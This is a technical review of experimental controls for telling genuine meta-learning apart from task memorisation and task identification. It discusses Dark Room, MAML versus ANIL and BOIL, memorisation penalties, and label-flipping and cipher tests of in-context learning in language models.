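# Experimental controls that separate learning content from learning to learn

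## What counts as learning to learn, and what can be mistaken for it

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many problems so that it can learn new ones faster. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) uses Thrun and Pratt's definition, under which an agent meta-learns if it improves more quickly on each new task, on average, than it did on past ones. The paper also describes work from 1990 onwards showing that a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, can improve on new problems even when its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay constant.

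Such a network may have acquired a procedure for learning. It may instead be recalling the problems in its training data, recognising which of them it now faces, or repeating a pattern of improvement that the data contained. Several of these produce better results as the network gains experience, so better results alone do not show which of them occurred.

A task is one problem with its own correct behaviour, and a task distribution is the collection of problems that training and test tasks are drawn from. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Each kitchen is a task because the pots and spices are in different places, and the robot practises in many kitchens so that it can adapt to a new one quickly. This practice, which updates the weights across many tasks, is called the outer loop, or meta-training. Adapting to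 one kitchen is the inner loop. Some systems adapt by taking a few gradient steps, which are small weight changes in the direction that reduces error. Others keep their weights frozen and adapt only through the context, which is the examples, or the record of observations, actions and rewards, that the network receives as input. Improvement through the context alone is called in-context learning.

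Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives numerical rewards for its actions but isn't shown the right answer. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. An episode is one run from a starting position to a fixed end, after which the environment resets, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in that run (many algorithms give later rewards less weight). In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on their own history, with no parameter updates. Some of these agents were trained on reward. Others were trained by behaviour cloning, which means learning to predict the action a demonstrator took at each moment, so any skill they have came from imitation.

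### From improvement to learning

Mitchell (1997) defines an algorithm as learning if its performance at a task improves with experience, and *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) adopts this definition. In the paper's example, a biologist has measured three specimens of a new insect, at 16, 12 and 15 centimetres, and has to predict the length of the next. The biologist has learned something if the measurements improve the prediction. Riddle (1999) observed in lecture notes that the definition is broad enough to include rote learning, as well as a database that answers queries better with experience because its users update its entries.

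Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, define a learning algorithm more tightly, as a function that takes a dataset of labeled inputs, {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, and a query x′, and returns a prediction y′ that improves as n grows. If the query is not in the dataset, Riddle's database no longer qualifies, because stored answers to old questions do not help with a new one. The definition allows any mechanism, so a network can satisfy it without doing anything that resembles gradient descent, and an experimenter can check it from outside by adding examples and measuring the error.

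To count as a learning procedure, a mapping that improves with more data must also do so on tasks unlike those it trained on. Kirsch and colleagues call a learning algorithm general-purpose if it learns on a wide range of tasks, which they require to include entirely different datasets, of handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. Gradient descent can learn any of these, while algorithms that a network has acquired by meta-learning often fail on a dataset unlike those they trained on. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) strictly defines a task as out of distribution if its probability is zero in training and above zero at test. A held-out task is a much weaker test, because it comes from the training distribution and just wasn't sampled during training.

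Crossing the two requirements gives Kirsch and colleagues four classes.

| Class | On tasks from training | On tasks unlike those of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task memorisation | Good from the start, no gain from examples | Poor |
| Task identification | Improves with examples | Poor |
| Zero-shot generalisation | Good from the start | Good from the start |
| General learning | Improves with examples | Improves with examples |

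Language model researchers call task identification "task recognition". Kirsch and colleagues observed these classes in real networks. As they increased the number of training tasks, one architecture moved from memorisation to task identification and then to general learning.

### Dark Room

Dark Room, a small navigation problem, illustrates the differences. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used it to test a method that trains a network to predict the next action in records of another agent's learning. The room is a grid of 9 by 9 squares, and any of the 81 squares may be the goal. The agent starts each episode in the centre and has 20 steps. At each step it moves one square left, right, up or down, or stays put. It receives its own coordinates but not the goal's. The reward is 1 each time it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.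 The goal stays in the same place across episodes, so what the agent discovers in one episode is useful in all the later ones.

Laskin and colleagues ran their Dark Room tests for 1,000 episodes, but an agent that searches systematically can find the goal within four. The agent starts in the centre, and the 80 squares around it divide into four blocks of 4 by 5, each with a corner next to the starting square. An episode is long enough to visit 20 new squares, so the agent can sweep one block per episode. Once it has found the goal, it can walk straight there in later episodes, since no square is more than eight steps from the centre.

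A memoriser follows the same route, fixed in its weights, in every episode, so its return stays flat at whatever that route earns. A task identifier wanders until it finds a reward and can identify which of the training goals it faces, then follows its stored route to that goal. It has no stored route to a square that was never a goal in training. A fourth kind of agent, not included in the table, copies a demonstrated improvement curve. It infers from its context how far along in training the demonstrator seems to be and acts as the demonstrator did slightly later, so its return rises at the demonstrator's pace and stops at the demonstrator's level. A general learner searches, goes back to wherever it found the reward, and can do this for goals or rules of movement that were never included in training.

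Laskin and colleagues deliberately chose environments that an agent cannot solve without trial and error, so a rising return cannot be explained by zero-shot generalisation or memorisation. Zero-shot generalisation would need some visible sign of the goal, which Dark Room lacks, and memorisation would produce a flat return. The remaining candidates are the identifier, the copier and the general learner.

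### What a rising curve leaves open

Take the identifier first. Suppose meta-training used K goals and the agent keeps a probability for each. Every empty square it visits rules out a goal and raises the probability of the rest, and a single reward makes one goal certain. A simple agent of this kind chooses its actions by the sum

P(action | context) = Σₖ P(goal k | context) × P(action | goal k)

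over the K goals. As the context grows the probabilities sharpen and the return goes up, with no learning beyond the choice among stored routes.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the corresponding rule for prediction problems as a memorising predictor. It uses Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities on evidence, and its prior (the starting probabilities) covers only the tasks in the training set. The paper's generalising predictor updates in the same way, but its prior covers the whole distribution that produced those tasks. Trained networks came to resemble both kinds in urn-drawing, regression and classification problems. Both predictors improve with context, and they differ only on tasks outside the narrower prior. If meta-training used all 81 goals of Dark Room, the two priors coincide, and no goal can separate identifying from learning. If it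 used 60 of them, only the other 21 can.

Identification is also a serious rival because it can be the best possible strategy on familiar tasks. Beck and colleagues point out that the probability distribution over tasks is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent with this distribution and its current position needs nothing more from its history to act optimally. A perfect identifier therefore does as well on the training distribution as any agent could, so the meta-training objective does not favour a more general procedure. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) describes its network in similar terms, as first extracting information about the task from its context and then acting on it, though the paper uses "task identification" broadly and the extraction is expected to carry over to unseen tasks. The difference between identification and learning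 to learn may also be a matter of degree. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) found in one regression setting that the generalising solution is roughly an underfitted version of the memorising one.

An agent trained to copy a learning algorithm is hard to classify, because a good enough copy is itself a learning algorithm. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, find it unsurprising that a network trained to imitate reinforcement learning behaves like reinforcement learning. If the imitation worked on every task, it would clearly count as a learning algorithm under Kirsch and colleagues' definition. But the agent's behaviour may depend on the stage of training that its context resembles rather than on the evidence in that context. In Dark Room, one reward is enough to identify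 the goal. An agent that still wanders for another hundred episodes after receiving that reward may be copying the demonstrator's rate of improvement, but a merely inefficient learner would produce the same learning curve.

Wang and colleagues also argue by elimination. The return rises while the weights stay frozen, and the test tasks can differ drastically from the training tasks, so memorised tasks cannot account for the rise. They write that the "only plausible explanation" seems to be a reinforcement learning process in the forward pass, the single computation that turns the network's input into its output. This argument is better than one based on the rising return alone, because it also requires test tasks that differ from the training tasks. But it rules out only memorisation, and there are other possible explanations.

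Their example is also closer to the training data than it sounds. It is a slot-machine problem from Laskin and colleagues' paper, in which the rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and even-numbered arms 95% of the time at test. Rewards under even arms were rare in training but not absent, so the test tasks do not meet the zero-probability standard.

### What a control has to do

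A control changes one factor that should have different effects under different explanations, and keeps everything else the same. A result supports an explanation only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation than under the others. A rising return on a training goal is about equally likely under all three remaining explanations, so it gives little reason to prefer any of them.

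The next test puts the goal on one of the 21 squares left out of meta-training. The identifier's return should stay low, while the general learner's should rise. The copier may also pass if it uses the rewards to locate the goal and copies only its pace of improvement from the demonstrator. Distinguishing the copier from the general learner requires another change, such as retraining on records in which the demonstrator improves faster. The copier should then improve faster to match, while an agent whose pace depends on the evidence it receives should change much less.

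Changing only one thing in an experiment is harder than it looks. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave a language model its own earlier attempts at a task together with their scores, and over repeated attempts it did better than the same model without this record. Inverting the scores should have lowered its performance to the no-record level or below if it was learning from reward, but should have mattered little if it was imitating its earlier attempts. With inverted scores, the model stayed well above the no-record level on all three benchmarks, and random or missing scores left its improvement over repeated attempts almost unchanged.

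In that version, though, the model kept adding new attempts to its record, so both the attempts and the scores differed between conditions. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second version on six models and two sets of programming problems, with the same five attempts in every condition and only the scores altered. Of 360 pairings of a model with a problem, 213 showed no gain over the no-record baseline. Another 133 showed a gain but did at least as well with some form of false score as with the true ones, and 14 did best with the true ones. Counting ties as insensitivity to reward biases these figures somewhat towards imitation.

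A null result like this needs a further check, because a model that could not read the scores would also produce it. Kwon and colleagues measured how likely the model was to reproduce a given attempt. Scores shifted that probability in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, but by at most about 14% as much as including the attempt in the record did. The model therefore did read the scores, but they had a small effect. The finding covers small and medium-sized prompted language models, and networks trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning may respond differently.

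A failed test can be as misleading as a passed one. Suppose an agent trained in the 9 by 9 Dark Room does badly in a 17 by 17 room. It may lack a learning procedure, or it may have received coordinates that never occurred in training and failed on them before it could learn anything. Swapping the effects of "left" and "right" in the original room would avoid this problem, because every coordinate, action and reward would remain familiar while the stored routes would stop working. The swap is also a harder test, because an agent that can learn where a goal is but assumes the controls are fixed would fail it.

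## Checking that the examples are used and that adaptation changes the model

The easiest control is the no-context baseline, which tests a meta-learner on new questions without the task's examples. If it answers as well without the examples as with them, it has learned one fixed function that covers all its tasks. Removing the examples should not change a memoriser's score, but it should reduce the score of an identifier or a general learner to the level of guessing.

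A network that always received five examples in training may fail on an empty context merely because it was never trained on one. Giving it examples from another task avoids this problem, because the input keeps its usual form and only the match between examples and question is lost. A network that relies on its examples should then answer according to the other task, and so do worse than chance when the two tasks have different answers.

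Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, turn the same idea into a definition. Write D for the task's examples, x\* for the new question, ŷ\* for the prediction and θ for the weights that come out of meta-training. Memorisation is complete when

q(ŷ\* | x\*, θ, D) = q(ŷ\* | x\*, θ) = E[q(ŷ\* | x\*, θ, D′)]

where q is the probability the model gives to a prediction, and E averages it over other sets of examples D′. Swapping the examples then changes nothing. Such a network can still handle new questions about its old tasks. It fails on a new task whose answers depend on the examples.

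### Tasks that no single function can solve

Yin and colleagues call tasks mutually exclusive if no single function can solve them all. A network has to use the examples to get a low training error on such tasks. If one function can solve all the tasks, the network can learn that function and ignore the examples.

Few-shot image classification can be set up so that the network needs the examples or so that it can ignore them. Each task has a few classes, with one or a few labelled pictures of each, and the network has to label new pictures of the same classes. Researchers usually renumber the classes at random in every task. Suppose a task has five classes, including dogs. Dogs may be class 3 in this task and class 1 in the next. A picture of a dog doesn't show which number dogs have in the current task, so a network that ignores the examples cannot do better than 20% accuracy. If dogs are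 class 3 in every task, the network can store that in its weights and doesn't need the examples.

Yin and colleagues ran the fixed version on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. They used 1,200 characters for training, gave each a permanent number from 1 to 20, and built tasks of 20 characters with one example of each. The learner was MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which trains a network's starting weights so that a few gradient steps on a task's examples adapt the network to that task. Accuracy before those steps, which is the no-context baseline for MAML, was 99.2% on the training tasks, so the examples could add at most 0.8 percentage points. On new characters, accuracy after adaptation was 7.8%, compared with 5% for guessing.

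Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, reported 95.8% on tasks of the same size with random renumbering. Their data augmentation was different, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 88 points. Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, trained a network without inner steps on renumbered tasks from MiniImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. The network stayed close to chance, as expected if no fixed function can solve the tasks.

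A network can pass the no-context baseline and still generalise badly. Yin and colleagues fixed the class numbers in MiniImageNet tasks with five classes and five examples of each. MAML's training accuracy rose from 21.0% before adaptation to close to 100% after it, so the examples clearly mattered. Yet on new classes MAML reached only 41.6%, while a nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies the label of the most similar example, reached 51.0%.

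Renumbering also doesn't show what the network uses the examples for. With familiar classes, a network that can already tell dogs from cats needs the examples only to find out which number goes with which animal, which is task identification. (Relabelled prompts for language models are similarly ambiguous.) With new classes, the network may do little more than compare pictures by features it already has.

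### Predicting an object's pose

Designers cannot shuffle labels that have a meaning of their own. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions. Drugs have to fit symptoms, so the designers cannot assign them at random. The network may then memorise its training patients and ignore the medical histories it should adapt to.

Their pose experiment has the same structure. They took 65 computer models of objects such as aeroplanes and sofas, and rendered 100 greyscale pictures of each on a table at random angles. The network has to give the object's angle relative to a reference pose, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each object is a task, with 15 pictures and their angles as examples and another 15 pictures as questions. The reference pose of a new object is arbitrary, so the network can work it out only from the examples. But there were just 50 training objects, few enough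 for a network to memorise every reference pose and recognise the object from the question picture alone.

On the other 15 objects, MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39. A conditional neural process, which condenses the examples into a summary and passes it to the part of the network that makes the prediction, had an error of 8.48. If the angles cover the scale evenly, always answering 5 would give an error of 8.33, so this network did no better than a constant answer. Yin and colleagues also found that the runs which memorised had lower training error than the runs which adapted, so a low training error was, if anything, a sign of memorisation.

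In a simpler experiment, Yin and colleagues could create or remove the problem by changing the input. The networks had to fit sine waves of different heights. When the input gave only the position along the wave, both methods learned to infer the height from the examples. They then added a code for the height to the input and replaced it with a random one at test time. The conditional neural process based its predictions on the code and did not use the examples.

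Their remedy limits how much the weights can store. A fixed function that handles all 50 objects has to contain 50 reference poses, while a function that works out the pose from the examples does not. So they penalise information in the weights θ that take no part in adaptation. They treat these weights as random, with a normal distribution q(θ) whose mean and variance are adjustable, and training minimises the average over tasks of

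−log q(y\* | x\*, φ, θ) + λ · KL(q(θ) ‖ r(θ))

Here y\* is the correct answer, φ is whatever the network derives from the examples, and r(θ) is a standard normal distribution. The logarithm measures the prediction error. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(θ) differs from r(θ), and it sets an upper bound on the information about the training tasks that θ can hold. The constant λ controls how heavily that information is penalised. If λ is too low, the network memorises, and if it is too high, the weights hold too little information to do the task.

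With this penalty, MAML's error on new objects fell from 5.39 to 2.26, and the conditional neural process's error fell from 8.48 to 2.89. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the conditional neural process's error only to 6.86. On the fixed-number Omniglot tasks, MAML's training accuracy before adaptation dropped from 99.2% to 5.0%, the level expected from guessing, and its accuracy on new characters rose from 7.8% to 83.3%. The same kind of network, trained on the same tasks, can therefore learn either to memorise or to adapt.

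Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, try to prevent memorisation by pushing the adapted weights of different tasks apart. They also tracked memorisation in MAML, whose accuracy before adaptation rose during training. Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma (2024), in *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting*, add random noise to the gradient to steer training away from the memorising solution.

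### How MAML works

The no-context baseline can show that adaptation has an effect, but not how much of the network it changes. Most of the debate about that concerns MAML, which has two training loops.

MAML starts from weights θ and draws a batch of tasks. For each task i it computes the error Lᵢ of the network f on the task's examples, and takes a gradient step of size α:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(f with weights θ)

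It then measures the error of the adapted network on fresh data from the same task. The outer loop adds up these errors over the batch and moves the starting weights, with step size β, in the direction that reduces the sum:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(f with weights θ′ᵢ)

Both gradients are with respect to θ. MAML discards the adapted weights and repeats the process with new tasks. The outer loop therefore optimizes the starting weights for the network's performance after adapting, regardless of its performance before. At test time, only the inner step is used, and it may run several times. On MiniImageNet tasks with five classes, Finn and colleagues reached 48.7% accuracy with one example of each class and 63.1% with five.

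They described two possible explanations for this success. The starting weights may be so sensitive that a small step greatly changes the network's behaviour. Or they may already produce features that suit many tasks, so adjusting mainly the top layer could be enough.

### Freezing the body

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, test which of the two explains MAML's performance. They divide a network into its head, the last layer, which turns features into class scores, and its body, everything before it. The head has to change because classes are numbered differently from task to task, so the two explanations differ only about the body. If MAML works by rapid learning, adaptation should change the body's features substantially, and preventing this should lower accuracy much more than it would if MAML works by feature reuse, where the effect should be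 small.

Raghu and colleagues trained networks with MAML in the normal way and then froze layers of the body during adaptation at test time. With one example per class, accuracy on MiniImageNet was 46.9% with nothing frozen and 46.3% with the whole body frozen. With five examples, it fell from 63.1% to 61.0%, so adapting the body added about two points. They also compared each layer's output before and after adaptation using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which gives a similarity of 1 for identical representations and 0 for unrelated ones. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head scored below 0.5.

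Freezing the body at test time doesn't show whether adapting it was useful during training. ANIL (almost no inner loop) removes the body's adaptation during training as well, so the inner loop changes only the head. On MiniImageNet, ANIL reached 46.7% accuracy with one example per class and 61.5% with five. On 20-character Omniglot tasks with one example of each character, it reached 96.2%, compared with 93.7% for MAML. It also matched or beat MAML on three reinforcement learning problems.

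Raghu and colleagues then discarded the head as well. In NIL (no inner loop), the trained network classifies a new picture by comparing its features with those of the labelled examples. NIL scored 48.0% and 62.2% on MiniImageNet, about the same as MAML. It would easily pass the no-context baseline test, since it has nothing to compare a new picture with if the examples are missing, but none of its weights change at test time. Showing that a system uses its examples therefore doesn't show that they change the network.

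They conclude that MAML succeeds mostly by feature reuse. They add that they studied mainly standard benchmarks, and the objections start with that limitation.

### Changing the benchmark, then the algorithm

Miranda and colleagues argue that the finding depends on the benchmark. They measure change as one minus the CCA similarity, which comes to about 0.1 for the body in Raghu and colleagues' MiniImageNet results. They built regression tasks meant to be more demanding. Each function to be learned is a small random network, and they control how much its body and head vary between tasks. MAML networks trained on 200 such functions changed by 0.36 during adaptation, and networks trained on an unlimited supply of sine waves changed by 0.44.

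So MAML can change a network's body. The benchmark may not be the only cause, because Miranda and colleagues also used a fully connected network, whereas Raghu and colleagues used a convolutional one, the usual type for images. A large change is also not necessarily useful, since Miranda and colleagues saw it even in networks that had overfitted to their training tasks. Raising the number of inner steps from 1 to 32 made little difference to the features or the error. They acknowledge that the obvious gap in their work is the lack of a test on real images.

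In *BOIL*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) kept the image benchmarks but changed the algorithm. BOIL (body only update in inner loop) reverses ANIL by updating the body during adaptation and keeping the head fixed. The table gives the accuracies they reported on MiniImageNet, in per cent, for tasks with five classes and five examples of each. For the "body alone" columns, they removed the head and classified each image by comparing its features with the average features of each class.

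| Method | What the inner loop changes | Whole network, after adapting | Body alone, before adapting | Body alone, after adapting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAML | Body and head | 61.8 | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| ANIL | Head | 63.0 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| BOIL | Body | 66.5 | 32.0 | 64.6 |

With the head and no adaptation, all three scored 20%, which is chance level. But MAML's body alone supports 64.6% accuracy before adaptation, more than the whole network reaches afterwards, which agrees with Raghu and colleagues. BOIL's body has low accuracy until adaptation doubles it, so a gradient-based meta-learner can work by changing its features when the design forces it to.

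BOIL also did better on unfamiliar data. After training on MiniImageNet, it reached 50.6% on tasks with different car models, against 44.6% for MAML and 46.6% for ANIL. Oh and colleagues admit that their settings suited BOIL, but report that it still wins when each method uses its own best settings. Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (*Meta-ticket*, 2022) also found an advantage for BOIL with larger image networks. After training on MiniImageNet and testing on bird species, BOIL reached 58.8%, MAML 54.4% and ANIL 53.9%. But when they trained a small fully connected network on flowers and tested it on general photographs, BOIL and MAML were level at about 36.5%.

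Chijiwa and colleagues also offer a rough explanation of why MAML's body hardly changes during adaptation. If the inner steps are small and the outer loop has converged, the gradient on a task's examples should also be close to zero, so adaptation changes little. As stated, the argument applies equally to the head, which does change. They describe proving feature reuse in MAML as an open problem.

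### A baseline with no meta-learning

If good features account for most of the performance on new tasks, ordinary training might be enough to produce them. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) merged all the training classes into a single classification problem, trained a network on it in the usual way and removed the last layer. For each new task, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the frozen network's features for the examples. They never trained the network to learn from a few examples, so the baseline has no meta-learning outer loop.

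On MiniImageNet, the baseline reached 62.0% with one example per class and 79.6% with five. MetaOptNet, a strong meta-learning method using the same type of network, reached 62.6% and 78.6%. An extra round of training, in which a fresh copy of the network also learned from the old one's outputs, raised the baseline to 64.8% and 82.1%. Tian and colleagues list MAML at 63.1% with five examples, but that figure comes from a much smaller network. Oh and colleagues got 68.5% from MAML with a network similar in depth to the baseline's, which closes about a third of the gap between 63.1% and the baseline's 79.6%.

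Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, found that deeper networks shrink the differences between methods when training and test classes come from similar data. When they trained on everyday objects and tested on bird species, a pretrained network with a new classifier did better than the meta-learning methods.

Raghu and colleagues tried a version of this control and got the opposite result. With five examples per class, features from ordinary classification gave 54.4%, and features from MAML gave 61.5%. But they used a small network and compared features directly, without fitting a classifier. Chen and colleagues found that small networks benefit more from training that pulls pictures of the same class together, which ordinary classification does not explicitly do. Network size and the choice of classifier may therefore explain the disagreement.

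A high score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that a meta-learning method learned anything about learning, since a network with no meta-training scores about as high. These results don't prove that the methods failed to do so.

### An inner loop that people wrote

A freezing test can refute rapid relearning. If a network keeps nearly all its accuracy with the body frozen, it did not need to rebuild its features for those tasks. But even if the test had come out the other way and every layer had changed a great deal, that wouldn't show that meta-training had discovered a learning procedure, because MAML's inner loop is gradient descent, which its designers built in. Finn and colleagues contrast MAML, which learns only the starting parameters, with methods that learn an update rule.

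The same goes for BOIL, whose body does change during adaptation. Gradient descent from random starting weights would still be a learning procedure, though a poor one with five examples. When MAML does well on a new task, meta-training's contribution is the starting weights, even if the task comes from an unseen dataset.

Nobody writes the inner loop of networks that adapt through their context, so their success could come from a procedure learned in training. But their weights are already frozen at test time, so the freezing test can't be applied to them. Raghu and colleagues suggest comparing two versions of the network instead. One processes all the examples together, so that it can adjust its features to the task. The other processes each example separately and then matches by similarity. In earlier results they cite for one such model, on MiniImageNet with one example per class, joint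 processing reached 44.2% accuracy and separate processing reached 41.2%, so most of that model's accuracy also came from features that did not depend on the task.

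## Relabelling tests on language models

During pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. A user can then give it a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, the text it has to continue. Nobody has a full list of the tasks in the pretraining text, so it is hard to find one that is new to the model. Many experimenters therefore keep a familiar task and change its labels. This tests whether a trained model uses the examples in its prompt, unlike shuffling labels during meta-training, which forces a network to use them.

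### One prompt with four sets of labels

In the prompt below, a model has to classify a film review by supplying the missing label. The first five rows are the lines of the prompt, and each column gives the labels for one version of it. The last two rows give the answer that each explanation predicts.

| Line of the prompt | Correct | Random | Flipped | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input: A warm and funny film. Output: | positive | positive | negative | foo |
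| Input: Two hours I will never get back. Output: | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| Input: Dull from start to finish. Output: | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| Input: The whole cast is superb. Output: | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| Input: I loved every minute. Output: | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| *Prediction of task identification* | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
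| *Prediction of learning the mapping* | positive | a guess | negative | foo |

A model that only identifies the task notices film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", and then judges the last review as it would have done anyway. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define this case by an equation:

P(y | x\*, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)) = P(y | x\*, {x₁, …, xₙ}, {y₁, …, yₙ})

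Here x\* is the new input and y is the answer. On the right, the inputs and labels are separate collections, so it makes no difference which label belonged to which input, whereas a model that learns the mapping depends on that pairing.

Experimenters usually score the random and flipped versions against the true sentiment. Suppose a model gets 80% with correct labels. It should still get 80% in both versions if it only identifies the task, but if it learns whatever mapping the prompt contains, it should fall to 50% with random labels and 20% with flipped ones.

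Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Even a good learner should not readily conclude from four examples that "positive" means "negative", because almost all the text it has seen uses the words in their usual senses. It might do so after forty, so the results of these tests depend heavily on the number of examples.

### Random labels

Min and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* and found that accuracy fell only slightly. They concluded that language models do not learn new tasks at test time. Most of their experiments used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion parameters.

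Pan and colleagues repeated the test on 16 classification datasets with larger models and up to 32 examples. They used GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion). With random labels, accuracy was above chance but changed little with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 percentage points with eight examples. With numbers in place of label words, small models did badly however many examples they had, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their accuracy with ordinary labels. Pan and colleagues concluded that random labels isolate task identification, that number labels isolate learning, and that only learning improves with scale.

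The two conditions differ in more than their labels, though, because the random-label prompts described the task in ordinary language and the abstract-label prompts had no description. Random labels also do not isolate identification in a model that learns from its examples, because it will learn something from the wrongly labelled ones too.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine datasets, with as many examples as the prompt could hold. They measured the probability of the right label as well as accuracy. Giving the examples random labels lowered the log probability of the right label in almost every case where the model did better than guessing when given correct labels. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the drop ranged from 0.04 on a paraphrase dataset to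 0.80 on news topics. On film reviews it was 0.51, so the typical probability of the right label fell by about 40%. The probability can fall that much without changing which label the model chooses, so accuracy often didn't show the effect. Kossen and colleagues think that Min and colleagues saw little effect partly for this reason, and partly because they used few examples, mostly small models and some tasks on which the models were close to guessing.

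They also built a task from private messages that two of them had sent each other, which could not have been in the pretraining text. The model had to say who wrote each message. LLaMA-2 did significantly better than guessing and improved with more examples. It may well have known in general how writing styles differ, but it could learn these two styles only from the prompt. On familiar tasks with labels that contradicted pretraining, however, performance levelled off before the models fully adopted the new labels, and extra instructions did not fix this.

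### Flipped labels

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, put 16 examples per class in the prompt and flipped a growing share of their labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all flipped, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, even at 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%.

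The same team compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version that Google had trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points. In the flipped-label test, answers were scored against the usual labels, so a model that learned the flipped ones would score below the level of guessing. No Flan-PaLM model did. The extra training improved performance on one supposed test of learning and worsened it on the other. The flipped-label test measures how strongly a model holds on to the usual meaning of a word as well as how well it can learn a new one.

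More recent results on small models are mixed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples. On film reviews, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model followed the flipped labels 52.6% of the time, which is about chance. Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts cannot override the meaning of labels at this size, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Since the two always differ, the rate would be zero for any model, even one that learned the flipped labels perfectly.

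The 52.6% figure is evidence only of how the model behaves when given eight examples. One flipped example lowered its accuracy on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the effect was still growing when the test stopped. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model adopted flipped labels for financial news, but it needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models of 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters improved on some flipped tasks as examples were added. These gains are evidence against a sharp minimum size for learning flipped labels, though they don't necessarily mean that most answers followed the flip.

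One of Krishna Kumar's results is a clear case of task identification. The Llama model had to judge whether two questions were duplicates. Its accuracy was 40.6% without examples, 78.4% with eight correctly labelled examples and 71.6% with eight examples whose labels were flipped. Accuracy therefore rose by 31 points even when every label was wrong. The examples presumably helped by showing what kind of judgement the task required, or how often each label should occur.

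### How much a new label requires a model to learn

Success with "foo" and "bar" is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because a model that can already judge sentiment needs the examples only to find out which label goes with which class. One clear review is enough to show this, and the same is true of flipped labels. Renumbered pictures of familiar animals have the same weakness. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may map the examples back to concepts from pretraining, which they say could count as an advanced form of task recognition. A stronger test has to change what the model must work out about the inputs.

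*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaces words in the reviews in two ways. In one version, each replaced word always gets the same substitute, so "school" becomes "apple" wherever it occurs. In the other, each occurrence gets a different random substitute. Both versions replace the same words, but only the first leaves a pattern to learn. The difference in accuracy between them therefore estimates how much the model learns from the prompt, separately from what it recognises in the unchanged words.

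With 20 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 72.3% on consistently altered product reviews and 64.7% on inconsistently altered ones. The gap grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with fifty. It was smaller on most other datasets, and a few combinations of model and dataset showed none. A 70-billion-parameter model had higher scores but no larger gaps, which fits poorly with the idea that learning grows with size. Fang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that models can decipher the substitution, but a much easier kind of learning from the prompt could also explain it. If "apple" keeps turning up in positive reviews, a model can learn that association without working out that "apple" stands for "school".

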